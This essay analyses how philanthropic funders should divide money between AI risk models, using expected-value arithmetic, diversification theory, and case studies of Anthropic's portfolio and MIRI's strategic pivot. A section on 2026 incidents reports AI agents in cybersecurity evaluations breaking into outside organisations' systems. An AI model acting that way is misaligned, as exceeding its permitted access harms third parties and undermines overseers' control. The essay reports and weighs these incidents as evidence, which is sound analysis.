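In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Stix and Maas proposed a way for scholars who emphasize AI's near-term harms and those who emphasize its long-term ones to cooperate despite such differences. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people can agree to adopt a measure without agreeing on why it is right.

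People who disagree about AI risk can still support the same law protecting whistleblowers. *AI 2027* gives one reason to support it, which is that a company might automate AI research in secret. Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks in the outside world to slow that process, but they can support the law because companies also hide ordinary failures. Once a legislature has passed the law, both sides can check that it includes the protections they wanted.

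People agree on the general aim of research funding but disagree about which research to support. Narayanan and Kapoor call research funding an area where "compromise is healthy", but they complain that existing safety research concentrates on harmful capabilities. They want to know how criminals and other attackers actually use AI. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm, is of limited help because its entries come from news stories, which journalists don't choose at random.

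*AI 2027* would put more emphasis on studying how models reason internally and whether people can supervise systems that outperform them. Kulveit and colleagues would pay anthropologists, economists and political scientists, among others, to find out when AI stops helping people and starts displacing their influence. They also want tests of how well AI systems can sway people's emotions or create new ideologies.

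A separate essay on AI risk management from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues for moving money away from testing models in isolation and toward research on the organizations and users around them. It compares examining only the model to the mistake of looking only at the levees after Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. The response to the hurricane included a $14.5 billion flood-control system, but the essay also blames depleted public services and other crumbling infrastructure for the deaths. It calls for bringing in experts who don't work for AI companies.

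Suppose three donors, one from each camp in the table, put $4 million each into a $12 million fund for "AI risk research". All three could sincerely sign the announcement, but once the grants go out, each may think that only a third of the money was well spent. Agreeing on the word "research" has let them diversify, which may be sensible, but it hasn't given them a robust option. Before pooling their money, they could each rank the same 20 applications to find out whether they agree on what to fund.

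Compromise is possible here, because a study of phishing gangs doesn't undo a study of deceptive models. Some research would also interest everyone. The joint statement in Asterisk calls for measurements that would show early on whether the world is heading towards the scenario in *AI 2027* or normal technology, and its authors say they are working on some. Narayanan and Kapoor also want researchers with opposing views to run studies together.

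Such work would be especially useful if catastrophic misalignment is what Narayanan and Kapoor call a speculative risk, one that further research might show to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before better measurements settled the question. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the reply from the *AI 2027* side, rejects the idea that anyone can separate out a category of speculative risks and give it lower priority. But people on that side should also want to know whether the risk is real, so this dispute gives neither camp a reason to oppose the research.

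### Restricting access or building resilience

Some measures that help under one risk model do harm under another. Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, developer licences, or a ban on releasing models that anyone can download and modify. These policies are attractive if the danger is an uncontrollable superintelligence, because governments can watch a handful of companies more easily than thousands.

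If the danger is that people misuse AI or use it to accumulate power, the same policies could make it worse. They strengthen the few companies allowed to build advanced models and leave only those companies' staff with the deep access that safety research needs. Many products would also depend on the same few models and share their weaknesses, much as worms spread in the 2000s because so many computers ran Windows. Society would be badly prepared if a restricted model leaked.

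Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the ability to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Many measures that build resilience are uncontroversial, such as early warning systems and a healthy free press. But resilience can also involve open model releases, more competition and several competing regulators, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control.

Adopting half of each approach can go wrong, even for a policymaker who gives each model a 50% chance of being right. The invented numbers below show how, assuming that exactly one model is right and that a single unrestricted developer is enough to cause the narrow catastrophe.

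| Policy | Value if narrow is right | Value if broad is right | Expected value at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict nearly all developers | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Restrict half of them | −8 | −4 | −6 |
| Open access, with strong defences | −10 | 10 | 0 |

The compromise leaves half the developers free to build the dangerous system, so it gives very little protection under the narrow model. It also concentrates the market enough to do some harm under the broad one. Whatever probability we assign to each model, at least one of the other policies does better than the compromise.

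These numbers assume that partial restriction gives hardly any protection. If restricting half the developers removed half the danger, the compromise would be worth 0 under the narrow model and still −4 under the broad one. One of the other policies would still have a higher expected value at every credence, but a cautious policymaker might reasonably choose the compromise, because its worst result would be −4 instead of −10. Some restrictions may give this kind of partial protection. For example, an export control that only delays a rival's system by a year could still give safety researchers a useful year. The argument against compromise is therefore strongest for catastrophes that a single careless developer can cause.

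Narayanan and Kapoor also object to calculating expected values at all. There is no useful class of past events, and no precise model, from which to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, so forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Nobody can be sure whether restricting AI makes catastrophe more or less likely. They recommend policies that remain useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

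That objection is strong when a government is about to restrict people's freedom, but it is less helpful to a funder who has to give her money to someone. If she chooses capacity in the earlier example where it is worth 6, she is acting as if her credence in the narrow model were between 40% and 60%, even if she never writes a number down.

The conflict also affects research capacity. Suppose a programme trains 20 policy researchers, and ten later promote licences for AI developers while the other ten promote open models. Each group might do valuable work if its risk model is right, but on this question they partly offset each other's work. A funder who counts all 20 as useful under both models will overestimate the programme's value.

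She can avoid some of this by looking for problems that both sides need to solve. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that people can keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI only if competing powers remain stable enough to build the necessary institutions. Experts on international security could work on that stability without first deciding how many companies should have powerful AI.

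### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anadolu Agency reported the same month that Anthropic's models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations.

Someone who favours the narrow model can point out that the agents did something their developers hadn't intended, and reached other organizations' systems in the process. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, and that an unreliable system would fail in less important settings before anyone trusted it with more. These systems did fail in testing, but the tests harmed outsiders before deployment, which is awkward for their view.

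Supporters of the broad model can reply that weak isolation and misconfigured tests are ordinary engineering failures that companies make when competition rushes them. Breaking into another company during a hacking test also falls far short of a plan to take over the world. Better security at the targets might have helped regardless of the agents' aims. According to Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor think their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems begin to improve themselves recursively, and a break-in isn't evidence of that.

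The incidents provide even less evidence about gradual disempowerment, which can happen without any AI system escaping or disobeying. The appearance of a more dramatic problem is not by itself a reason to think gradual disempowerment is less likely.

The incidents seem to support the narrow model more, but perhaps not by much. Suppose the funder starts with 50% credence in the narrow model and thinks such incidents were 1.5 times as likely if it is right. Her credence rises to 60%, and capacity now has to be worth more than 6 instead of 5 to beat a technical project worth 10. If she thinks they were three times as likely, her credence rises to 75% and capacity has to be worth more than 7.5. She might also conclude that both kinds of catastrophe have become more likely, which would be a reason to give more money but not to change how she divides it.

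## When an altruistic funder should split the money

Financial advisers tell savers to diversify, and many donors follow the same advice. Savers have a good reason to follow it. Suppose a saver has $100,000 in an investment that is equally likely to leave her with $50,000 or $150,000. On average she neither gains nor loses, but losing $50,000 would hurt her more than gaining $50,000 would please her. If her satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her wealth, the gamble is worth only as much to her as a guaranteed $86,600. If she divides the money equally between two such investments that rise and fall independently, she is more likely to end up near the middle, and the gamble is worth about $93,100 to her.

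A donor who wants to do the most good in expectation doesn't have an investor's reason to diversify. The hundredth person she saves matters as much as the first, and cutting the probability of catastrophe by two in a million is twice as good as cutting it by one in a million. Karnofsky, who was then running the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), argued in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) that a foundation has less to fear from failure than an investor does, because doing no good has no consequence comparable to bankruptcy.

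### Landsburg's argument for backing one cause

In *Giving your all* (1997), the economist Steven Landsburg concluded that most donors should support a single charity. He imagines a donor who plans to give $100 to CARE, an aid agency, today and $100 to the American Cancer Society tomorrow. If a stranger gave CARE $100 today, the donor would hardly skip CARE and give to the cancer society instead. Her own $100 gift to CARE is therefore no reason to switch tomorrow, since CARE's work is nearly as short of money after one gift as before it.

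This holds even if she is unsure which charity is better. She chose CARE for the first $100 on incomplete information, and she has the same information when she gives the second.

The mathematics is short. Suppose two causes already have *x* and *y*, and a donor adds *a* to one and *b* to the other, with *a* + *b* fixed. If *U* is the good that results and her gifts are small, then

*U*(*x* + *a*, *y* + *b*) ≈ *U*(*x*, *y*) + *aU*₁ + *bU*₂,

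where *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the good that one more dollar does in each cause. She gets the highest total by giving everything to the cause where that number is larger. naml.us' *The one charity theorem* extends the proof to any number of charities and notes that exact ties are extremely unlikely.

Marginal Revolution's *Should we diversify our charitable giving?* (2006) quotes Tim Harford's suspicion that donors who scatter small gifts care more about feeling good than about doing good. In *On giving to charity*, Salmon objects that people don't have a fixed sum to give. If someone would give $100 to the best cause alone, but $80 to it and $60 to one half as good when splitting, then splitting does more good. This objection may hold for individuals, but it matters less to a foundation that has already set its budget.

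The proof also requires the gifts to be small. According to Econlib (2008), only someone both extremely wealthy and extremely generous could turn the most important cause into the second most important. EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* adds that a gift to a very small charity can also break this condition. Such gifts are common in AI safety. By one donor's count, the median grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI risk among other things, was about $8,200 in late 2022. An ordinary donor could pay for a whole project of that size and have money left. But she could give the rest to the next project under the same risk model, so small recipients alone don't give her a reason to split between models.

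### Diminishing returns

The main exception to Landsburg's rule is a budget large enough to use up the best opportunities. Suppose a funder has a budget *B* and spends *x* of it on the narrow model and the rest on the broad one. As before, *p* is her credence in the narrow model. To keep the two models equally tractable, let *f*(*x*) be the good that *x* does under either model if that model is right. The expected value of her grants is

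*pf*(*x*) + (1 − *p*)*f*(*B* − *x*).

If returns diminish, she should divide the budget so that the last dollar does as much good on one side as on the other:

*pf*′(*x*) = (1 − *p*)*f*′(*B* − *x*).

With logarithmic returns, each doubling of the money adds the same amount of good, so *f*′(*x*) = 1/*x* and the solution is *x* = *pB*. At credences of 0.6 and 0.4, she splits the money 60/40. With square-root returns, four times the money does twice the good, and the ratio between the two sums is (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25, a split of about 69/31.

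Karnofsky's guess about returns falls between these cases. He thought a funder giving tens of millions of dollars a year to a cause like risks from advanced AI could pay for the best opportunities, and that giving ten times as much would only about double what the funder achieved. This was an intuition from 2016, and he applied it only to additional money at that scale. If the same ratio held at every scale, returns would be proportional to *x*^0.30 and the split would be about 64/36.

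The last two columns of the table assume that the field already spends 80 on the narrow model and 20 on the broad one.

| Returns to money | Share for narrow work, starting from nothing | Where the next small grant does more good | Extra broad funding needed to equalize them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | Narrow | None |
| *x*^0.9 | 98% | Narrow | None |
| Square root | 69% | Broad | 16 |
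| Ten times the money, twice the good | 64% | Broad | 25 |
| Logarithmic | 60% | Broad | 33 |

Matching the split to one's credences is therefore correct only with logarithmic returns. If returns diminish very slowly, a funder starting from nothing should still put almost everything into the likelier model. If they diminish faster, she doesn't need to be very precise. With square-root returns, a budget of 100 and a credence of 0.6 in the narrow model, the best split has an expected value of 7.21, compared with 7.07 for an even split and 6 for putting everything into the narrow model. A funder who can't decide whether her credence is 0.5 or 0.6 therefore loses very little by guessing.

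For a small donor, the field's existing spending matters more than the ideal split. Suppose the field already spends 80 on narrow work and 20 on broad work, and the donor gives the narrow model a probability of 0.6 and the broad model 0.4. Under logarithmic returns, another unit of money adds 0.6/80 = 0.0075 on the narrow side and 0.4/20 = 0.02 on the broad side, so she should give everything to broad work even though she thinks the narrow model is more likely. A donor with 50 to give would put 40 into broad work and 10 into narrow work, because marginal returns are equal when the totals are 90 for narrow work and 60 for broad work.

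A field can therefore be diversified even if each donor funds only one side. If a thousand small donors with these credences gave one after another, each to the side where the money would do more good, their gifts would bring the field to a 60/40 split and keep it there.

The advice to fund the neglected side also depends on tractability. If a dollar of narrow work achieved three times as much as a dollar of broad work, the marginal value on the narrow side would be 0.0225, and the next grant should go there. Narrow work could well be that much more tractable, given that Kulveit and colleagues knew of no concrete plan against gradual disempowerment. But the lack of a plan may mean that few people have looked for one, so the first good proposal could be worth a lot.

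### Learning, coordination and comparative advantage

People also recommend splitting because a funder learns more by trying several approaches. Suppose she has 10 units to spend on detecting deception in AI systems. Method A has a 50% chance of working, and method B independently has a 40% chance. A method that works returns 1 for every unit she spends on it, and one that fails returns nothing. If she puts everything into A, her expected return is 5.

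If she instead spends 1 unit testing each method and puts the other 8 into one that works, the expected value rises to 6.5. Testing only A is better still, at 6.8, because she would switch to B if A failed. Testing several methods at once becomes better than testing one when there are more of them. If she adds a method C with a 40% chance of working, testing A and B together has an expected value of 7.46, which beats testing A alone or all three.

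Wanting to learn is a reason for a funder to pay for a few small trials and then concentrate her money. It is a weaker reason to split the money permanently between risk models, because a successful project rarely shows which model is right. For example, if a detector catches deceptive systems in a laboratory, she still doesn't know whether such systems would have caused a catastrophe.

Karnofsky hoped that a broad set of causes would make a funder's track record easier to judge. If each of ten long shots has an independent 10% chance of success, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 10% for a single long shot. If none does, the funder has some evidence that she is choosing badly. This test works for prison reform, where results are visible, but much less well for AI risk, where success means that no catastrophe happens, which might have been true without the funding.

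Coordination is a better reason for a small donor to split. Suppose ten donors with 10 units each see that broad work is the better buy and all give to it on the same day. The field's split between narrow and broad work goes from 80/20 to 80/120, when the right split of 200 units is 120/80. They would have reached it if each had given 4 units to narrow work and 6 to broad work. If they had instead given in turn or published their plans, most of them wouldn't have needed to split.

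A donor should also ask how a large foundation will react. If the foundation is determined to keep the field at 60/40, it will offset her gift to broad work by moving some of its own money to narrow work, and the overall split won't change. She can still influence which projects get money, so she might as well concentrate her giving on whichever side she judges better.

The argument from comparative advantage favours specialised donors. A former security engineer may be much better at choosing technical projects than studies of labour markets. In the 80/20 field with logarithmic returns, her technical grants would have to achieve about 2.7 times as much as her other grants before she should prefer the crowded technical side. Expertise can probably make that much difference if she would otherwise be choosing nearly at random.

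Opening a second area also takes staff time. Karnofsky found a large benefit in having one full-time employee on a cause, with one to three colleagues who knew enough to give informed feedback. A foundation with four employees could hardly do that for two causes.

### Fairness between worldviews

Karnofsky's essay is mainly about choosing between causes that differ much more than risk models do. He uses "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at companies could spare over 200 hens from cages for each dollar. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a year of human life for about $100. Someone who values a hen's year of life as much as a person's would conclude that the campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar, while someone who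 thinks hens don't suffer in any way that matters would conclude that they do none.

Karnofsky's case for splitting the money rests partly on diminishing returns. Suppose a funder has ten worldviews to choose from, and one is five times as good as each of the others. If a tenth of the budget achieves 1 unit of good in any of the other nine, and ten times the money achieves only twice as much, then putting everything into the best worldview is worth 10, while spreading the money evenly is worth 5 + 9 = 14. Spreading stops being better once the best worldview is nine times as good as the rest. Karnofsky says that the argument fails if one worldview is better by orders of magnitude. This exception is in tension with his own example of the hens, where the ratio is unlikely to be near 1.

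The condition is easier to meet for risk models. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 differ by a factor of only 1.5, so differences in tractability and existing funding would have to be large to turn that into a factor of 100.

His other argument is about fairness. People with different values who don't yet know which of them will be rich might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money will spend some of it on what the others care about. On his assumption about returns, a rich person who spent nine-tenths of her money on the others' priorities would lose only half of what she could have achieved by her own standards, and the others would gain a great deal.

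This argument doesn't apply well to a funder choosing between risk models. She treats nobody unfairly by funding only the model she thinks most likely, since everyone involved wants to prevent the catastrophe. Fairness matters more when the disagreement is partly about values. Two people could agree on every fact about gradual disempowerment and still disagree about whether a comfortable, powerless humanity would be nearly as bad as extinction.

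Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, objects to giving each cause a fixed amount every year. Suppose that this year the last million dollars does 3 units of good in narrow work and 1 in broad work, and that next year the figures will be reversed. A funder who gives each side the same budget in both years could instead move a million from broad to narrow work this year and a million back next year. Each side would lose 1 unit and gain 3, so each would be better off by its own standards.

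Sempere accepts that more elaborate versions could allow such trades but considers them hacks, and thinks the inconsistency points to deeper problems. But the inconsistency seems to come more from the fixed annual budgets than from the split. If both sides could foresee the change, letting each save money or borrow from its future budget would produce the same gain.

The foundation has revised its account since 2016. An abstract of Karnofsky's *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (2018) describes dividing capital into "buckets" for different worldviews, using the credence in each, the total value at stake and "fairness agreements" between them. *Worldview diversification*, which Klemin announced as new in the newsletter after Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, puts more emphasis on the idea that some moral frameworks can't be compared on one scale. Coefficient Giving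 therefore generally divides money by how credible it finds each worldview, and admits that this won't maximize impact by any single standard. It also gives diminishing returns as a practical reason for splitting the money. In 2026 it is still expanding in several directions, with more money for AI and biosecurity and $1 billion for GiveWell's recommended charities.

A funder could apply the same idea to facts by working out the best allocation under each risk model and then averaging the allocations. *Pragmatic Bayesian diversification of giving* defends a method like this. With constant returns and projects worth 10 under their own model, she would give 60% to narrow work and 40% to broad work, for an expected value of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2, compared with 6 for backing only narrow work. The post raises the worry that such a method implicitly introduces risk aversion, and that seems right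 here, since she gives up 0.8 in expected value and gains only a sense of balance.

### The wish to make a difference oneself

Many donors still want to split after hearing all this. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) suggests that such donors are averse to risk in the difference they personally make. Its example is Mustafa, who has $1,000 and is choosing between a malaria charity and a deworming charity. He thinks that the malaria charity is slightly better in expectation, but that each has a 50% chance of doing no net good in the long run. If he splits the money, the chance that he achieves nothing falls to perhaps 25%, but that doesn't mean he has made the world safer.

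Greaves and colleagues show the difference with a coin toss. The numbers below measure how good the world ends up, with their small bonus for option B set at 1.

| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 |

Option A leaves the world at 20 or 10, with equal chances, and option B leaves it at 21 or 10. Anyone who cares only about how the world turns out should choose B. But a donor who chooses A makes a difference of 10 however the coin lands, while one who chooses B makes a difference of 0 or 21. If she values her own difference by its square root, she will choose A, and would do so until the larger number for B passed 40. (The paper puts the threshold at 22.5, which appears to be a slip.)

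The problem gets worse with several donors. In another of their examples, Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe option that saves two lives but does a small harm, or a risky one that saves either no lives or four. The risky options are linked so that exactly one succeeds. If both donors take the risk, they save four lives for certain and do no harm. If both play safe to protect their own records, they still save four lives but do the harm twice.

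If exactly one risk model is right, two funders can cover both possibilities by specializing, one in narrow projects and the other in broad ones, although one of them will turn out to have achieved nothing. If each funds some of both, each has to pay for two sets of expertise, and together they get roughly the same coverage.

A funder who was risk-averse about the fate of the world might not split the money at all. Greaves and colleagues describe someone who courts political parties before an election to gain influence over whichever one wins. If she dislikes ambiguity about her own influence, she will court both parties. But if she dislikes ambiguity about how the country will fare, she will tend to court only the party whose victory she expects to be worse. Similarly, a funder who thought the narrow catastrophe would be much worse than the broad one might give everything to preventing the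 narrow one.

Greaves and colleagues claim that wanting one's own life to have mattered isn't pure benevolence, though they don't claim it is wrong. This wish seems a poor reason for a foundation to split its money, although it may tempt a programme officer who has to show her board a success every few years.

### Grants that fail together

A funder with a good reason to split the money still has to check that her grants don't all depend on the same assumption. Suppose she makes five grants, each with a 50% chance of success. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all five fail is about 3%. Now suppose that they can succeed only if AI companies give outside researchers deep access to their models. There is a 62.5% chance that the companies will, and with that access each grant has an 80% chance of success. Each grant's overall chance is still 50%, but the chance that all five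 fail is now about 37.5%. Adding more grants that depend on the same access would barely reduce it.

In both cases she can expect 2.5 successes. If each success adds the same amount of good, correlated failure doesn't reduce the expected total. Correlation matters when successes have diminishing returns, as money does, so that the first one provides most of the value. If a single working method is worth 10 and further ones add nothing, the independent grants are worth about 9.7 in expectation and the correlated ones about 6.2.

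Two grants can depend on the same assumption even when one is labeled "technical" and the other "governance." For example, a test for deception and a proposal for licensing AI developers could both be useless if the decisive systems are secret military ones. To find these connections, a funder could write down what would have to be true for each grant to matter, and look for assumptions that recur.

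One of those shared assumptions may be that her own judgement is sound. *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell*, a 2026 forum post about global health funding, raises the concern that when money is concentrated in one funder with one mindset, a single error of method or philosophy can spread through the whole system. AI risk funders could face the same problem. If one person chooses ten grants because the applicants reason as she does, the grants are less diversified than they look. Several independent funders might do better, even if each specialised.

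Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) described a portfolio within a single AI company. Anthropic said it didn't know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe and sketched three kinds of scenario. In the optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In the intermediate ones, a catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic ones, the problem is essentially unsolvable, so nobody should build very advanced AI.

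Anthropic planned to develop both techniques for making systems safer and ways of finding out how safe they are. It expected the techniques to matter most in intermediate scenarios. In pessimistic scenarios, the techniques' failure would be evidence the company could use to persuade others to stop. In optimistic scenarios, Anthropic might turn to helping policymakers with structural risks.

This portfolio covered different levels of difficulty for one technical problem much more thoroughly than it covered different risk models. Conflict and shifts of power became prominent mainly in scenarios where the technical problem turned out to be easy. All of the research also rested on the assumption that a safety-minded company should work with the largest models. If such companies speed up a dangerous race, as Anthropic recognized they might, that harm counts against the whole portfolio.

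Some related commitments have since changed. In 2023 Anthropic said it planned to commit to building models above a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the industry to coordinate on the speed of progress, and the news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to hosting outside evaluators.

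The changes matter most for the pessimistic scenarios. Evidence that AI can't be made safe is useful only if someone acts on it, and under the policy Semafor described, whether Anthropic stops depends partly on how close its rivals are. There may also be less time to gather the evidence. In 2023 Anthropic saw only the beginnings of AI speeding up AI research, but in September 2026 it said, according to Reuters, that Claude "leads" about a quarter of the work of building its next models. That figure relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

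### Projects and capacity

Diminishing returns, coordination and correlated failure are all reasons to have a spread of targeted projects, usually across the field as a whole. None of them is by itself a reason to fund general capacity, because a funder could address all three with targeted projects alone, as long as these served different risk models and rested on different assumptions.

The funder can treat capacity as one more thing to buy. Diminishing returns can justify giving it a share of the money, but the size of that share depends on how much capacity achieves compared with the projects. Suppose capacity has its own square-root returns, and under either risk model it achieves half as much as the same money spent on the right project. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the best shares are proportional to 0.6², 0.4² and 0.5², so the funder should put about 47% into narrow projects, 21%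 into broad ones and 32% into capacity. If capacity achieves only a fifth as much as the right project, its share falls to 7%.

Capacity can also fail all at once if one training programme supplies most of a field's new researchers, because they will have learned from the same teachers and may share the same mistaken beliefs about what matters. Two smaller programmes with different founders might be a better hedge, even if each is a little less efficient. A funder may be able to redirect capacity when she learns more, which distinguishes it from a spread of projects, and the value of capacity depends on how often she would do so.

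## Keeping the choice open until more is known

A traveller whose plans may change can pay extra for a refundable ticket. The refund has option value because it lets her decide later, when she knows more. If nothing she could learn would make her cancel the trip, the refund is worth nothing to her, even if she feels unsure when she books.

The value of information is how much a decision improves, on average, when the decision-maker learns something first. In the earlier example, the funder has credences of 0.6 and 0.4 in the two models, and each project is worth 10 under its own model. Her best choice now is the narrow project, with an expected value of 6. If she could learn for certain which model is right before choosing, she would always get 10, so perfect information is worth 4 to her.

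Real studies are less reliable. Suppose a study has a 55% chance of pointing to the right model, whichever it is. A result in favour of the broad model would lower her credence in the narrow one from 60% to about 55%, and she would still fund the narrow project, so the study is worth nothing for this decision. If the study is 80% reliable, the same result lowers her credence to 27% and she switches. Following the study then gives her an expected value of 8, rather than the 6 she would expect without it.

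The agent incidents of 2026 had no value of this kind for a funder who already leaned towards the narrow model. If they were evidence for that model at all, they only made her more confident in the grant she already preferred.

### Paying for research or saving

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, use this reasoning to defend the view that the most important feature of our actions is their impact on the far future. They grant, for the sake of argument, that we know of nothing that would help the far future more than malaria nets help people now. But if more information would very probably reveal something better, society could pay for research into which interventions work. It could also put money into a fund that pays out when a good enough opportunity appears. A sceptic would therefore have to show both that nothing available now has more than a negligible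 effect and that such an opportunity will almost certainly never appear.

This is a good reply to the sceptic, but it is less useful to a funder who already thinks preventing an AI catastrophe is worth her money. She wants to know whether research or saving is better than funding a technical project today, and Greaves and MacAskill don't make that comparison. Their guess about direct work is fairly favourable. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI-driven catastrophe this century, and think $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would cut that risk by at least 1% in relative terms, or 0.001 percentage points. They admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for such estimates.

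They also say the case for research holds only if later governments or philanthropists "take due note" of the results. If there is a 70% chance that research identifies the right risk model, and a 70% chance that whoever controls the money then acts on it, the chance that the research changes anything is only 49%.

### How likely she has to be to learn

Let *q* be the chance that the funder learns which model is right in time to act on it, and let *r* be convertibility. If she learns, she can direct her capacity to the right model and get 10. If she doesn't, she falls back on the narrow model, which is worth 6 in expectation. The average is 6 + 4*q*, and after the loss from conversion, capacity is worth

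*r*(6 + 4*q*).

If *r* is 0.8, capacity is worth more than the narrow project only when *q* is above 0.375. It is worth 6.4 when *q* is 0.5 and 5.44 when *q* is 0.2. If *r* is below 0.6, capacity is worth less than the narrow project even if she is certain to learn the answer.

Her confidence matters as much as her chance of learning. The table keeps convertibility at 0.8.

| Credence in the narrow model | Best project now | Capacity, with a 50% chance of learning | Chance of learning needed to break even |
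|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 6 | 25% |
| 60% | 6 | 6.4 | 37.5% |
| 70% | 7 | 6.8 | 58% |
| 80% | 8 | 7.2 | 100% |
| 90% | 9 | 7.6 | Impossible |

At 90%, even perfect information would gain her only 1 unit, and she would give up a fifth of the value to be able to use it. Two funders can therefore agree on how good a training programme is and reasonably disagree about whether to fund it.

This formula subtracts the conversion loss whichever kind of work the money ends up funding. That fits generalists, who still have to specialize whatever she learns. She could instead pay a team to start on narrow work now and switch if the evidence turned against the narrow model. This team loses value only when it switches, so it is worth 6 + 4*qr*. With the same numbers that is 7.6, and even at a convertibility of 0.3 it is 6.6. By this calculation, it is the best choice so far. But the team has to do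 the narrow work as well as the project would have and then be willing to give it up, which would be hard for people who chose the work because they believed in it.

### What transfers between technical and governance work

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with smarter-than-human AI, made roughly this kind of switch. It did mainly technical research until about 2022, then turned to policy and public communication. Its current work gives some idea of which skills carry over.

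Knowledge of how AI systems and computer chips work is useful in both technical research and governance. According to MIRI (2025), its governance team has studied whether the computing power used for frontier AI could be monitored, and wants to know what tamper-proof checks on chip use would require. A policy expert without technical colleagues would struggle with either question. Clear writing, good administrators and general research ability are also useful in both fields.

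Technical training doesn't provide familiarity with legislative procedure or the trust of people in government. MIRI sought staff with policy experience and writers who could make dense technical ideas accessible. It also wanted someone to measure which arguments worked and someone to manage its relationships with journalists and allied groups. One reader of MIRI's strategy update on the EA Forum had already wondered whether people hired largely for technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment could switch to this kind of work.

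Moving in the other direction is probably harder. A political scientist could tell engineers what a regulator needs from a safety test, but she would need retraining to do the mathematics or programming.

An organization's earlier choices also limit its later ones. A group of mathematicians can judge another mathematician much better than it can judge a lobbyist, so it tends to hire more mathematicians. Its founding agenda attracts people who share its assumptions, and its reputation determines who will listen to it and about what. A funder who asks only whether the staff could retrain will overestimate how easily the organization could change direction.

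### MIRI's change of direction

MIRI has changed course more often than most organizations. MIRI (2024) recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the problem of making such AI safe. It later concentrated on building a community, then on mathematical theory, and then, from 2017, on more engineering-heavy research. In December 2020 it announced that this research had "largely failed". MIRI was at least able to abandon a research programme, although Bostrom's worry was whether a project could abandon a prototype after years of work.

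But the change was slow. MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 largely looking for a better plan, while supporting its old research on a smaller scale. In an end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) reported yearly expenses of between $5.4 million and $7.7 million for 2019 to 2023, so those two years cost at least $10.8 million. It began to pivot in 2023 and spent much of 2024 hiring and training. One reader complained that the update had barely any details of what MIRI had done that year, and a member of its communications team replied that much of their energy had gone into "revving up". The first big product of the new strategy, the bestselling book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, appeared in 2025, more than four years after MIRI gave up on the old one.

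MIRI kept its leaders, its name and some of its donors after the change. In 2024 it didn't know whether people who had paid for technical research would also pay for communications. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that 155 returning donors provided 62% of the $1.8 million that individuals gave. With matching funds, the total was $3.4 million, short of the $6 million goal. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. These figures don't show how many earlier donors didn't return, but they suggest that much of MIRI's support was for the organization and not just for its old agenda.

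MIRI's most specialized team, Agent Foundations, did not stay at MIRI after the change. It worked on the theory of how an intelligent agent should reason and make decisions, and Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, had become pessimistic that this work would produce useful results in time. Senior leaders considered giving the team a different focus or hosting it as an independent group, but MIRI announced in 2024 that it and the team would part ways at the end of June. A member of the team wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the decision process had taken up much of their research time in the first half of the year, and that grant and job applications followed.

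For MIRI, the team's convertibility was close to zero. The field lost less, because the researchers planned to carry on independently. Someone who had written but not published an open letter against the decision talked to the team and came to believe the researchers would be better off outside an organization that wasn't hopeful about their work. The researchers also had other possible employers. ALTER (2024), a group based in Israel, reported that its American sister project had recently hired researchers in mathematical AI safety.

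A smaller change in strategy might have wasted less. In a footnote to the strategy update, a staff member named Lisa argued that research was still MIRI's main comparative advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted to direct it towards technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards. That work would have drawn on more of the existing researchers' knowledge.

MIRI's example is less relevant to a choice between risk models, because MIRI didn't change its own in these years. It still expects a superintelligence that nobody can control to kill everyone, but no longer expects researchers to solve the problem in time. If the evidence began to favour gradual disempowerment, MIRI might find it harder to change course than it did in 2023. A commenter on the strategy update worried that if alignment research appeared to make progress, MIRI would lose too much credibility to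 move on to other messages about AI risk. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would also make it awkward for MIRI to campaign about labour's share of income.

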